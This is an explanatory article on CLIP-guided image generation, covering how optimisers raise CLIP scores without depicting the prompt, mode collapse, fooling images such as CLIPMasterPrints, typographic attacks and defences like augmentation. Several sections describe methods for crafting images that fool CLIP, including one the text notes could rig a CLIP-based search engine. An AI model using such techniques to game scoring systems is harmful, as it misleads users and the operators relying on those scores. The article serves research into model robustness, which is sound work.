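# Adversarial vulnerability and mode collapse in CLIP-guided image generation

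## What is CLIP-guided image generation, and how can it fail?

CLIP-guided image generation is a family of methods that use CLIP to make or alter images to match a written description. CLIP is a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that together score how well an image fits a text. A generator produces an image, CLIP scores it, and an optimisation procedure changes the image (or the generator itself) to raise the score. OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021, and within months artists and researchers had connected it to several existing generators, because the combination needed no new training data and ran on a single graphics card.

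CLIP-guided generation can fail in two characteristic ways. The CLIP score can rise without the image ever showing what the text describes. A generator trained to raise the score can also lose variety until almost all its images are the same.

### CLIP and the CLIP score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Both embeddings have the same length, so a picture and a sentence become points in one shared space. In a common small version of CLIP, each embedding has 512 numbers, and the image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches.

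At the start of training the embeddings mean nothing. They acquire meaning through a matching task. The training procedure takes a batch of N images with their N captions, embeds them all, and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives a table of N × N numbers. Only the N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. For image i, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

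where s_ij is the similarity of image i to caption j and τ is a scaling constant. A matching term runs the other way, from each caption to all the images. The loss falls when true pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart, hence the name "contrastive" training (the C in CLIP). Nothing in it asks whether a picture looks real. It asks only that the right caption beat the wrong ones.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If t is the embedding of the text and v that of the image, then

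CLIP score = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

The score can range from −1 to 1, but *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) found no negative values, and most fell between zero and about 0.4. To make the scores easier to read, it multiplies the cosine by 2.5, while *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) multiplies it by 100. Published scores can therefore be on different scales, and a cosine of 0.3 can appear as 0.75 in one paper and 30 in another.

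Tests on ordinary pictures gave good reason to trust the score. Hessel and colleagues used it to grade image captions and compared the results with about 17,000 expert ratings. Its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, an established measure that has the advantage of comparing each caption with several written by people. In another test, they paired each true caption with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody had adjusted the pictures in these tests to raise their score, whereas CLIP-guided generation adjusts every picture to do so.

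### The generators

Most of the early work used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator, which turns a random list of numbers called the latent code into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal generator as one whose images match the training set in both quality and diversity. BigGAN and StyleGAN come up often in the literature on CLIP. BigGAN covers the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet dataset, while a StyleGAN model usually covers one kind of thing, such as faces, dogs or churches.

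Diffusion models instead generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over a hundred steps or more. Training adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the added noise.

### Where CLIP can act

The earliest methods left the generator frozen and searched for a good latent code. Ryan Murdock's BigSleep did this with BigGAN. Katherine Crowson's VQGAN+CLIP did it with VQGAN, a generator that assembles images from a learned codebook of visual elements. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, set out the loop:

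1. Start from random pixels, or from a photograph to edit, and encode them as a latent code.
2. Generate the image and make many altered copies of it, with random crops, flips, colour shifts and noise.
3. Embed each copy with CLIP, measure its distance from the embedding of the prompt, and average the distances.
4. Compute the gradient of that average, back through CLIP and through the generator, with respect to the latent code.
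5. Move the code a small step in the direction that lowers the distance, and repeat, 400 times in their experiments.

The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout. The method worked surprisingly well, with human raters giving its images 4.6 out of 5 for matching the prompt, against 2.7 for minDALL-E, an independent and much smaller version of OpenAI's DALL-E.

Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, applied the same idea to editing with StyleGAN. Here the search has to change one thing about a picture and keep the rest, so their loss has extra terms:

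D(G(w), t) + λ₁ ‖w − w₀‖ + λ₂ L_ID(w)

G(w) is the image that the generator G makes from the code w, and D is the cosine distance in CLIP's space, which is one minus the CLIP score. The second term keeps the new code near the original code w₀. The third uses a face-recognition network to penalise any change of identity. One edit took 98 seconds on a consumer graphics card. For faster edits, Patashnik and colleagues also trained a small network for each prompt. Each network took 10 to 12 hours to train and could then edit any face in 75 milliseconds.

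Such a search can only find images that the frozen generator can produce. No latent code of a dog generator yields a cat, for example. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by using CLIP to train the generator's weights. The method starts with two copies of a trained generator. The source generator stays frozen, and the adapted generator is trained towards a target text such as "sketch" without any example images, often within minutes. The simplest training objective is the global CLIP loss, which measures only the distance D(G(w), t) between each generated image and the target text. Gal and colleagues found that it failed consistently, and proposed the directional CLIP loss, which compares the change from the source image to the adapted image with the change in the text.

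With a diffusion model, CLIP can steer the sampling itself. At each step the model predicts the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner image. In the version that Nichol and colleagues tested, CLIP guidance shifts this mean:

μ̂ = μ + γ Σ ∇ₓ ( f(x) · g(c) )

Here x is the current noisy image, c the caption, f and g the two encoders, and Σ the variance of the step. The guidance scale γ sets how strongly CLIP influences the image. The public CLIP had never been trained on noisy images, so they trained new versions on noisy images.

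CLIP can also serve as a reward, with no gradient passing through it to the image. The mildest form is reranking, in which a system makes many images and keeps the one with the highest score. For some comparisons with DALL-E, Nichol and colleagues kept the best of 256. Reinforcement learning instead updates the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. This difference matters for fooling CLIP because reranking can only pick among images the generator would have made anyway, whereas training on a reward can lead the generator to make images it wouldn't have made before.

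### What has taken CLIP's place

Following CLIP's gradient is no longer the usual way to make an image match a text. Its main successor, classifier-free guidance, needs no outside judge. The diffusion model trains on captioned images, with some of the captions blanked out, and so learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. During sampling, the procedure exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

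ε̂ = ε(x, no caption) + γ [ ε(x, caption) − ε(x, no caption) ]

where ε is the predicted noise. Nichol and colleagues compared the two methods in 2021 by asking people to choose between pairs of images, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Classifier-free guidance came out ahead on matching the caption (110.9 against 29.3) and by a wider margin on realism (82.7 against −73.2).

CLIP is still used in image generation, but as a text encoder. Stable Diffusion, the open model that popularised diffusion, passes the prompt through CLIP's text encoder and uses the output as an input to the generator. Ordinary sampling doesn't try to raise a CLIP score, although a doctored prompt can still mislead the encoder. Newer models rely less on CLIP even for encoding text. According to *oboro* (2025), CLIP copes poorly with complex syntax and with lettering inside images, which is why Stable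 Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 pair it with T5, a larger language model. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) describes how systems such as Qwen-Image go further and use full-scale language models as the text encoder. FLUX.2 is part of the same trend. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports that the newer encoders have about 24 billion parameters or more, compared with about 124 million for CLIP's, but questions whether the generators need anything so large.

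A direct comparison in *i1* (2026) also found that encoders from the T5Gemma family gave better images than a recent CLIP-style model. But *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) chose a multilingual CLIP for its Chinese-language generator because CLIP, like the generator, learns from pairs of images and texts.

### The failures

An adversarial solution is an image, found by the optimisation itself, that scores well with CLIP but does not show what the text describes. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a latent-code search started from a picture of a dog, with the prompt "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the image still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

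An adversarial input is a prompt or image that someone has altered on purpose to mislead a system. Liu and colleagues also made one by searching for a tiny change δ to the pixels of an ordinary photograph, no larger than a set limit ε, that would raise its CLIP score as far as possible. The altered photograph looked the same as the original but scored far higher. Someone could use this method to make a picture rank well in a search engine built on CLIP.

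The two cases are nearly identical mathematically, since both follow the gradient to increase the score. They differ in where the misleading image comes from. A person supplies an adversarial input and intends it to mislead, whereas in the dog example everyone wanted a cat and the optimiser still produced the wrong image. Defences against outsiders, such as screening user uploads, don't prevent this second kind of failure.

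Mode collapse is a loss of variety, where different latent codes yield nearly the same image. The problem predates CLIP. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) described generators that always produce the same output, and traced this to a discriminator that judges each image separately and so cannot push the images apart. CLIP also scores images one at a time. Suppose a generator of varied dogs is trained towards the text "cat" with the global CLIP loss. If one particular picture of a cat has the highest score, the loss is lowest when every latent code produces that picture, so the generator may lose variety even if each image is a good cat. Searching for a single latent code cannot cause this kind of collapse, because it makes one image per run and does not change the generator.

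### Measuring quality and variety

Intra-LPIPS is the most common measure of variety in work on adapted generators. It builds on LPIPS, a distance between two images that compares their features inside a neural network and tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts generators to very small sets of example images, usually ten. To compute intra-LPIPS, it generates 1,000 images and groups them by the training example each most resembles. It then averages the LPIPS distance between images within each group, and averages the results over the groups. A generator that only copies its examples scores zero. For a face generator adapted to ten Modigliani paintings, simple retraining scored 0.41 and the paper's method scored 0.60.

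When the only target is a text, there are no training examples to cluster around. Gal and colleagues therefore group the generated images around representative images from the same set, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Ojha and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Image Generation* (2022) also used the measure throughout training to show that adaptation methods lose diversity at very different rates.

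FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, pass both sets through Inception, an image-classification network, and record the mean m and covariance C of its internal features for each:

FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr( C + C_r − 2 (C C_r)^½ )

The subscript r marks the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Poor image quality and missing variety both raise the FID, so you can't tell from a high FID alone which one caused it.

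Precision and recall measure the realism and variety of generated images separately. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) represent 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images as points in a classifier's feature space. Around each real image they draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres, roughly the share that look realistic. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images, roughly the share that the generator could plausibly produce. When they restricted a StyleGAN to its most typical outputs, the faces were of high quality but similar in pose, colour and background, and precision was high while recall was low. Mode collapse onto realistic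 images would also give high precision and low recall.

The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, uses no real images at all:

IS = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's distribution over categories for one image, p(y) is the average of those distributions over all the images, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the set spans many categories. It measures variety only between categories, so a generator that repeated one flawless image per category could still get the highest score.

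## Why can raising the CLIP score fool CLIP instead of improving the image?

CLIP learned to match captions to pictures from the internet, and for such pictures a higher score usually means a better match. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Training did not make CLIP's scores reliable for such images. An optimiser that can set the values freely may produce one of them, and some score higher than real photographs of the thing described.

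### How small changes add up

CLIP guidance doesn't strictly need a generator. In the simplest version, which *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes, the optimiser starts from a blank canvas and adjusts the colour values directly. At each step it computes the gradient of the CLIP score, a list with one entry per colour value. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value alone increased. Write s(x, t) for the score of image x with text t, and g for the gradient. For a small change δ to the image,

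s(x + δ, t) ≈ s(x, t) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Now suppose that no colour value may change by more than a small amount ε. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ s(x, t) )

This is the fast gradient sign step, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced to make image classifiers fail. This version replaces the gradient of the classifier's error with the gradient of the CLIP score.

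If the image has n colour values and the average gradient entry has size m, the step raises the score by about ε·m·n. The gain therefore grows with n even though the limit ε stays the same. Random noise of the same strength changes the score much less, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. If the gradient entries are equal in size, the typical effect of noise grows only with the square root of n, so for an image of the size CLIP uses, the step is about 390 times as effective. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph using an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

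Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such failures occur because neural networks are nearly linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected extreme nonlinearity. Designers build networks from almost linear parts because those are easier to train, but small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a nearly linear function's output. The success of a single straight step supports this explanation, since the step relies on the linear approximation above.

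### Why the optimiser doesn't draw a cat

Turning a dog into a cat means changing the ears, muzzle and eyes together, and a half-finished version may look like neither animal. The gradient measures only how small changes to the current image affect the CLIP score, so it contains no information about the finished cat. The small change that raises the score fastest is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Each such step raises the score, so the optimiser keeps making these changes instead of trying others.

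A nearly blank image can get a higher CLIP score than a real photograph. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (October 2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues started from a white canvas and changed one random colour value at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the CLIP score for a chosen caption. They used no gradients. After 50,000 attempts per caption, the search had changed an average of 0.29% of the colour values, or about 440, and the canvas still looked almost blank. Yet for captions naming the 1,000 ImageNet categories, its average score had risen from 0.18 to 0.33, while real photographs of those categories averaged 0.27.

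Gupta and colleagues then gradually blended each canvas into a real photograph of its target. The score often fell sharply, sometimes below the scores of both endpoints, and recovered only as the blend approached the photograph. An optimiser that accepts only improvements could not follow that path. A straight blend is only one route between two images, so a better one may exist, but the score doesn't help the optimiser find it.

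The high-scoring canvases are also fragile. Cropping, blurring, resizing or compressing them lowers their scores, and their high scores carry over poorly even to a CLIP model that differs only in the size of its image patches. A canvas given the same number of random changes, made without regard to the score, matched its caption no better than chance. The search had therefore fitted the canvases to the quirks of one network.

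### The two FuseDream cases

In *FuseDream* (2021), Liu and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to give a photograph a far higher CLIP score while leaving it almost unchanged. They concluded that any starting picture has an image with a falsely high score close to it.

Their other example, in which the image stayed a dog although the prompt was for a cat, came from a search through the latent codes of a frozen BigGAN. They repeated the search using AugCLIP, their name for the CLIP score averaged over randomly altered copies of the image. The dog soon became a white cat, and the plain CLIP score rose by about as much as it had in the first search. BigGAN could therefore make a cat that scored just as well on plain CLIP, but the first search reached a high score before producing one.

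These single examples don't show how common the failure is, but a broader comparison in the same paper gives some idea. Liu and colleagues took images that BigSleep had made from captions and measured how often a model picked the true caption from a list of 100. CLIP picked correctly for 91.9% of BigSleep's images and 82.8% of real photographs. A separate image-and-text model picked correctly for only 28.8% of BigSleep's images, against 68.6% of the photographs. Some of that drop may come from BigSleep's odd, painterly style, which the separate model had not been trained on. Still, BigSleep's images beat photographs under CLIP and did far worse under the other model, so part of their CLIP score must be specific to CLIP.

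### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, asked whether a single image could fool CLIP for many unrelated captions at once. Their search minimised

L(x) = − minₖ s(x, cₖ)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the target captions. Minimising L means raising whichever caption's score is currently the lowest. An average would have let the search do very well on a few captions and ignore the others.

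They looked for such images, which they called CLIPMasterPrints, in three ways:

- **Free pixels.** The search starts from random pixels and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps, with no limit on how far the image may change. The result looks like noise.
- **A limited change to a picture.** The search starts from an existing picture and takes repeated gradient sign steps, but keeps every colour value within 15 of its original, on a scale from 0 to 255. The picture stays recognisable, with visible artefacts.
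- **Evolution.** An evolutionary algorithm proposes latent codes, the image decoder from Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures, and the scores decide which codes the next round builds on. This takes many more rounds but needs no access to CLIP's weights. The result is an unrecognisable pattern.

One test used the titles of ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real works scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. In another test, Freiberger and colleagues targeted 25 random ImageNet categories and counted how many real validation images of those categories scored lower than the fooling image. They repeated the count for the other 975 categories, which the search had never used.

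| Search | Score with the ten artwork titles | Real images outscored, 25 target categories | Real images outscored, 975 other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Limited change | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| Evolution | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |

ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, so the free-pixel image beat all but one of 1,250 photographs. The results for untargeted categories are perhaps more surprising. Freiberger and colleagues attribute them to categories with related meanings, such as ImageNet's many kinds of dog. To check, they made images for half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", and found that the images scored only slightly lower on most of the remaining terms.

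The weakness extends beyond one version of CLIP. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models with related training, gave fooling images clearly higher scores than real ones, while a CLIP model with an older type of image encoder scored the two about equally. *FoCLIP* (2025) raised CLIP scores by 27.3% on average with a method also designed to preserve the image's appearance.

Freiberger and colleagues tried to teach CLIP to reject such pictures by training it further on ImageNet. They added noise and new fooling images to every batch and gave these additions a special label. The old fooling images then scored poorly, but running the search again on the retrained model produced a new image that scored about as well as real photographs.

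### The gap between images and texts

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings. Training is supposed to bring a photograph and its caption together, but even a good match usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Liang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that images and texts occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart.

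According to Liang and colleagues, the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings exists before training starts. A network with random weights maps all its inputs to embeddings within a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their cones point in different directions, and contrastive training keeps them apart.

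Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why training leaves a gap between image and text embeddings. The loss only requires each image to be closer to its own caption than to the others. Early in training, the embeddings in each cluster lose their spread along the line between the two clusters. After that, moving all the texts towards the images would shorten every distance by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, so the loss can fall almost to zero with the gap still there. Their proof assumes tight starting clusters, which they also observed in untrained CLIP models. The question isn't settled, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including too little training, mismatched pairs and captions that leave out much of the image.

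Freiberger and colleagues argue that the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings leaves room for scores higher than any natural picture can reach. If real photographs stop at about 0.3, an unnatural image may still land closer to the text. Text embeddings also lie close to one another, which may explain why one image can score well on many captions. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between pairs of text embeddings. A point in the middle of the text region would therefore have an average cosine of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.51) with all of those texts. An image that moved towards this middle would score higher on every caption at once, which fits the free-pixel image's nearly identical scores on ten unrelated titles.

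Even the limited-change search moved a picture's embedding a long way. The altered picture still resembled the original to a person, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. That is lower than the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured between the CLIP embeddings of unrelated photographs, though they may have used another version of the model.

To test their explanation, Freiberger and colleagues moved all image embeddings a quarter of the way along the gap towards the texts, and all text embeddings a quarter of the way towards the images. They chose this distance to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The existing fooling images then scored much lower, with the free-pixel image outscoring 3.2% of real images, down from 99.92%. This is weak evidence on its own, because such images are fitted to one exact model and might fail after many kinds of change.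 Images made specifically for the shifted model are a fairer test. Narrowing the gap made CLIP harder to fool, but these images still outscored 63.2% of real images with free pixels, 44.6% with a limited change and 38.6% with evolution.

Chowers and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a wider gap makes CLIP's choice of caption more sensitive to noise in the embeddings, and they found the same in real models. This is only indirect support, because they added random noise to embeddings, whereas an optimiser changes pixels specifically to raise the CLIP score.

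The nearly blank canvases are the strongest reason to doubt that the gap fully explains why CLIP can be fooled. Gupta and colleagues also ran their search on DINOv3, an image network with no text encoder and hence no gap between images and texts. The target for each canvas was the average embedding of one ImageNet category, and 85.8% of the canvases ended up closer to their own category than to any of the other 999. Within CLIP, however, captions were much easier targets than individual images. Most likely, any such network can be fooled by changing the pixels of its input, and the gap makes CLIP considerably easier to fool when the target is text.

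### What a frozen generator prevents

A generator limits the search because the optimiser can no longer set pixels one by one. It changes a latent code w, and the image is whatever G(w) turns out to be. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the code is

∇_w s = Jᵀ ∇ₓ s

where J describes how each colour value responds to each number in the code. Any pixel pattern that the generator cannot produce drops out of this product. A StyleGAN trained on faces has little means of adding an arbitrary speckle to a cheek, so much of what would fool CLIP is out of reach.

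How much protection this gives depends on the generator. BigGAN still allowed the false cat. The decoder in the evolutionary search was also frozen, and it reduced the search from 150,528 numbers to 3,136, but it was designed to reproduce almost any picture and could also produce patterns that fooled CLIP. VQGAN can produce a similarly wide range of images. When Crowson and colleagues left its latent code unconstrained, the images tended to lack structure, and patches of unwanted texture often remained even after they averaged the score over altered copies of the image.

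The starting code also matters, because a generator learns to make good images only from codes like those used in its training. Part of BigGAN's code represents the object category, and Liu and colleagues normally started that part from one of the 1,000 categories BigGAN had learned. When they filled it with random numbers instead, the images were still noise at the end of the optimisation.

Training the generator's weights removes much of the remaining protection, because each update changes which images the generator can produce. If a faint pattern raises the CLIP score, the generator can learn to add it to every image. Ordinary GAN training would discourage this because the discriminator would learn to detect the pattern, but the global CLIP loss includes no discriminator and no comparison with real images.

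In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal and colleagues found that a generator adapted under the global loss fooled CLIP by adding pixel-level perturbations. They also plotted the embeddings of images from a dog generator trained towards "cat", alongside those of real cat and dog images. In the plot, the generator first reaches adversarial solutions, and later its images all collapse into one small region.

They also use the contrast between the two kinds of search. Before each training step, their method briefly optimises some latent codes with the weights frozen, then trains only the layers whose codes changed most. Because a frozen generator tends to produce realistic images, these layers should be the ones that can make a realistic change. The method still uses the global loss, but only to choose the layers, which it trains with the directional loss.

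### Writing the answer in the picture

Some shortcuts are visible in the image. CLIP responds to written words, so an image may score well for "peas" because it contains the word "peas". *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) documented this in images made with VQGAN and CLIP. Letters from the prompt appeared in the pictures for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police", alongside shapes and colours that suited the word.

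Researchers suspect that CLIP links written words to the objects they name because of its training data. Packets, shop fronts and road signs often carry the name of the thing they belong to, so in ordinary photographs the word is good evidence for the object. For a prompt such as "stop sign", the lettering is part of a correct picture. But the optimiser can also raise the CLIP score by adding the word without the object.

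To test how closely CLIP links written words with the things they name, Materzyńska and colleagues rendered category names as black-and-white images of text and matched photographs to them using only the image encoder. CLIP chose the right word for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, while guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. When shown an image of a random string of letters, CLIP picked the same string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. This suggests that CLIP can recognise spelling to some extent even when a word has no meaning.

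If CLIP's ability to read text is partly separate from its ability to recognize what an image shows, it should be possible to remove it. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a linear projection that reduces CLIP's embeddings from 512 numbers to 256, keeping what a photograph has in common with its category and discarding what it has in common with any text pasted on it. When they guided VQGAN with these reduced embeddings, the pictures kept the visual idea and largely lost the letters. On photographs with a misleading word added, the projection raised CLIP's accuracy from 33.0% to 40.6%, but on unaltered photographs it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 50.4%.

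Adding text to an image can still make standard CLIP models misclassify it, as Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) showed in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. People can spot written words more easily than faint pixel patterns. But in CLIP guidance, averaging the score over altered copies of the image does much less to discourage words, because letters stay legible after a small shift or a change of colour.

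## Do random augmentations and other constraints prevent fooling?

Averaging the CLIP score over many randomly altered copies of an image, known as augmentation, stops much of the fooling that relies on faint pixel patterns. It does little against errors that survive a crop or a change of colour, such as written words. For the results to look like pictures, the search usually also needs a limit on which images it can reach.

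### Averaging over altered copies

Liu and colleagues define AugCLIP as

s_Aug(x, t) = E_a [ s( a(x), t ) ]

where s is the plain CLIP score of an image x with a text t, a is a random alteration, and E_a is the average over all such alterations. Each alteration combines a random colour change, shift, resize and cutout (which blanks out part of the picture). The optimiser estimates the average from a handful of random copies at each step.

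A faint speckle raises the plain score because each dot suits the gradient at one pixel. If the image shifts by three pixels, the dots land where the network responds differently, and a cutout deletes some of them. A pattern raises the average score only if it works on most of the altered copies. Few speckles do, but a cat's ears remain recognisable after all four alterations. The alterations shouldn't distort what the score measures, since CLIP's training pictures already varied in colour, viewpoint and position.

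Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, plotted the gradient of the CLIP score for various pictures and captions. For plain CLIP, the gradient bore no visible relation to the caption and had a blocky structure, which they attributed to the way the image encoder divides a picture into patches. When they averaged the gradient over copies of the picture with random noise added, the blocks faded and the gradient somewhat resembled what the caption described.

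In the dog-to-cat test, only the search on AugCLIP produced a cat. That search also raised the plain CLIP score, while the search on plain CLIP did not raise the AugCLIP score to match. AugCLIP also resisted the fast gradient sign method that had fooled plain CLIP.

Liu and colleagues then tried the alterations separately. Each affected the images differently, and using all four together produced the best-looking results. They judged this by eye on a few prompts, so the test gives little evidence of how often augmentation works.

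There are better numbers for CLIPDraw, a method introduced by Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021). Its optimiser adjusts the position, thickness and colour of a few hundred curved strokes instead of pixels, and averages the CLIP score over copies of the drawing with random crops and changes of perspective. Ganz and Elad ran CLIPDraw on 100 prompts with and without the averaging, then used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to one of the 100 prompts. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

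| Judge | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 1% | 70% |
| ConvNext | 2% | 31% |

Without augmentation, the other models could recognise essentially nothing of the prompt in the drawings, even though the optimiser had raised the drawings' CLIP score throughout the run. Augmentation accounts for the entire improvement, because nothing else changed. The gap between ViT-H/14 and ConvNext is harder to interpret. Unlike ConvNext, ViT-H/14 has the same general design as the CLIP model that guided the drawings, so some of the 70% may reflect quirks that similar models share. ConvNext may also be worse at recognising drawings.

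### Choosing where to start

FuseDream, the full method of Liu and colleagues, combines AugCLIP with a different way of searching BigGAN's latent codes. An ordinary search starts from one random code and can get stuck near it. FuseDream proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random codes, generate their images and compute the AugCLIP score of each.
2. Keep the k best codes, with k usually 5 or 10.
3. Write the new code as a weighted sum, w₁ξ₁ + … + w_kξ_k, where ξ₁ to ξ_k are the codes kept and every weight starts at 1/k.
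4. Adjust both the weights and the codes for 1,000 steps to raise AugCLIP.

The weighted sum changes how the search moves, but it doesn't expand the range of images BigGAN can make. A small change to one weight shifts the whole code towards or away from one of the starting codes. Because that starting code can be far away, the search can leave a poor region that local steps would not escape.

On 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, FuseDream did far better than BigSleep, the earlier search with BigGAN. The last two columns of the table give the share of images for which a model picked the true caption from 100 candidates.

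| Images | FID | Inception Score | CLIP picks caption | Separate model picks caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 6.09 | 34.88 | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 66.46 | 13.32 | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, k = 5 | 21.16 | 34.26 | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| FuseDream, k = 10 | 21.89 | 34.67 | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| DALL-E | 27.5 | 17.9 | – | – |

The last column is the most relevant to fooling. A model not used in the search recognised FuseDream's images almost as often as real photographs, so most of their match with the caption was real. CLIP still recognised them more often than it recognised photographs, which suggests that some of the score remained specific to CLIP. The Inception Score probably overstates FuseDream's quality, because BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, whose categories the Inception classifier also uses. The FID was good only for its time, and GLIDE, a diffusion model also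 from 2021, reached 12.2.

These figures are for the whole method, so they don't separate the effect of AugCLIP from that of the starting codes. In a smaller comparison, Liu and colleagues maximised AugCLIP with BasinCMA, a slower optimiser that relies less on gradients, without selecting and mixing starting codes. After about five minutes, it had failed to make a realistic pineapple or motorbike helmet, both of which FuseDream made in similar time. After about 30 minutes, its images matched their prompts. At least in these examples, the starting codes mainly made the search faster, whereas in the dog-to-cat test, changing the score alone determined whether a cat appeared.

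### Limiting what the search can draw

The effect of augmentation depends on what the optimiser can change. Frans and colleagues used CLIPDraw's procedure, including augmentation, to optimise pixels directly instead of strokes, and got interesting textures but no coherent shapes or colours. When they kept the strokes and dropped the augmentation, the drawings scored high but looked like nonsense. Only strokes and augmentation together gave recognisable drawings. Strokes severely limit the image. With 16 of them, the Eiffel Tower is a few straight lines, and fine textures are almost impossible to draw.

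VQGAN can produce almost any texture, so Crowson and colleagues limited its latent code instead. To the CLIP loss they added a penalty on the size of the code,

α · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ²

where the zᵢ are the N numbers in the code and α sets the strength of the penalty, which fades as the image develops. An element of the code now has to raise the CLIP score enough to justify its size, and those that contribute little shrink towards zero. In side-by-side examples, the penalty gave the images better structure and finer detail. Liu and colleagues used a blunter limit with BigGAN, cutting off every random number in the code at −2 and 2.

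Another way to discourage fine patterns is to start the search at low resolution. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a search that begins with an image of 64 by 64 pixels and increases the resolution to 128 after 900 steps and 224 after 1,800, so the large shapes are in place before fine detail becomes possible.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimise all resolutions at once. Their image is a sum of layers, from a single coloured cell up to the full 224 by 224 grid, with each layer stretched to full size:

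image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

P_r is the layer with r by r cells, and the tanh function keeps the colours within range. The coarse layers favour large shapes because, by the chain rule, the gradient for a coarse cell is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers. A speckle pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so its effects mostly cancel within a coarse cell, while the effects of a change that suits the whole region add up.

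Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of their search. Optimizing the pixels without constraints produced adversarial noise. Using augmentation and three CLIP models together introduced some structure, but the image still lacked coherence. Adding the layered image made the result coherent in 100 steps, without a generator. The layers were not sufficient without augmentation, and Fort and Whitaker lack a full theory of why the combination works. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, although the images also have roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs.

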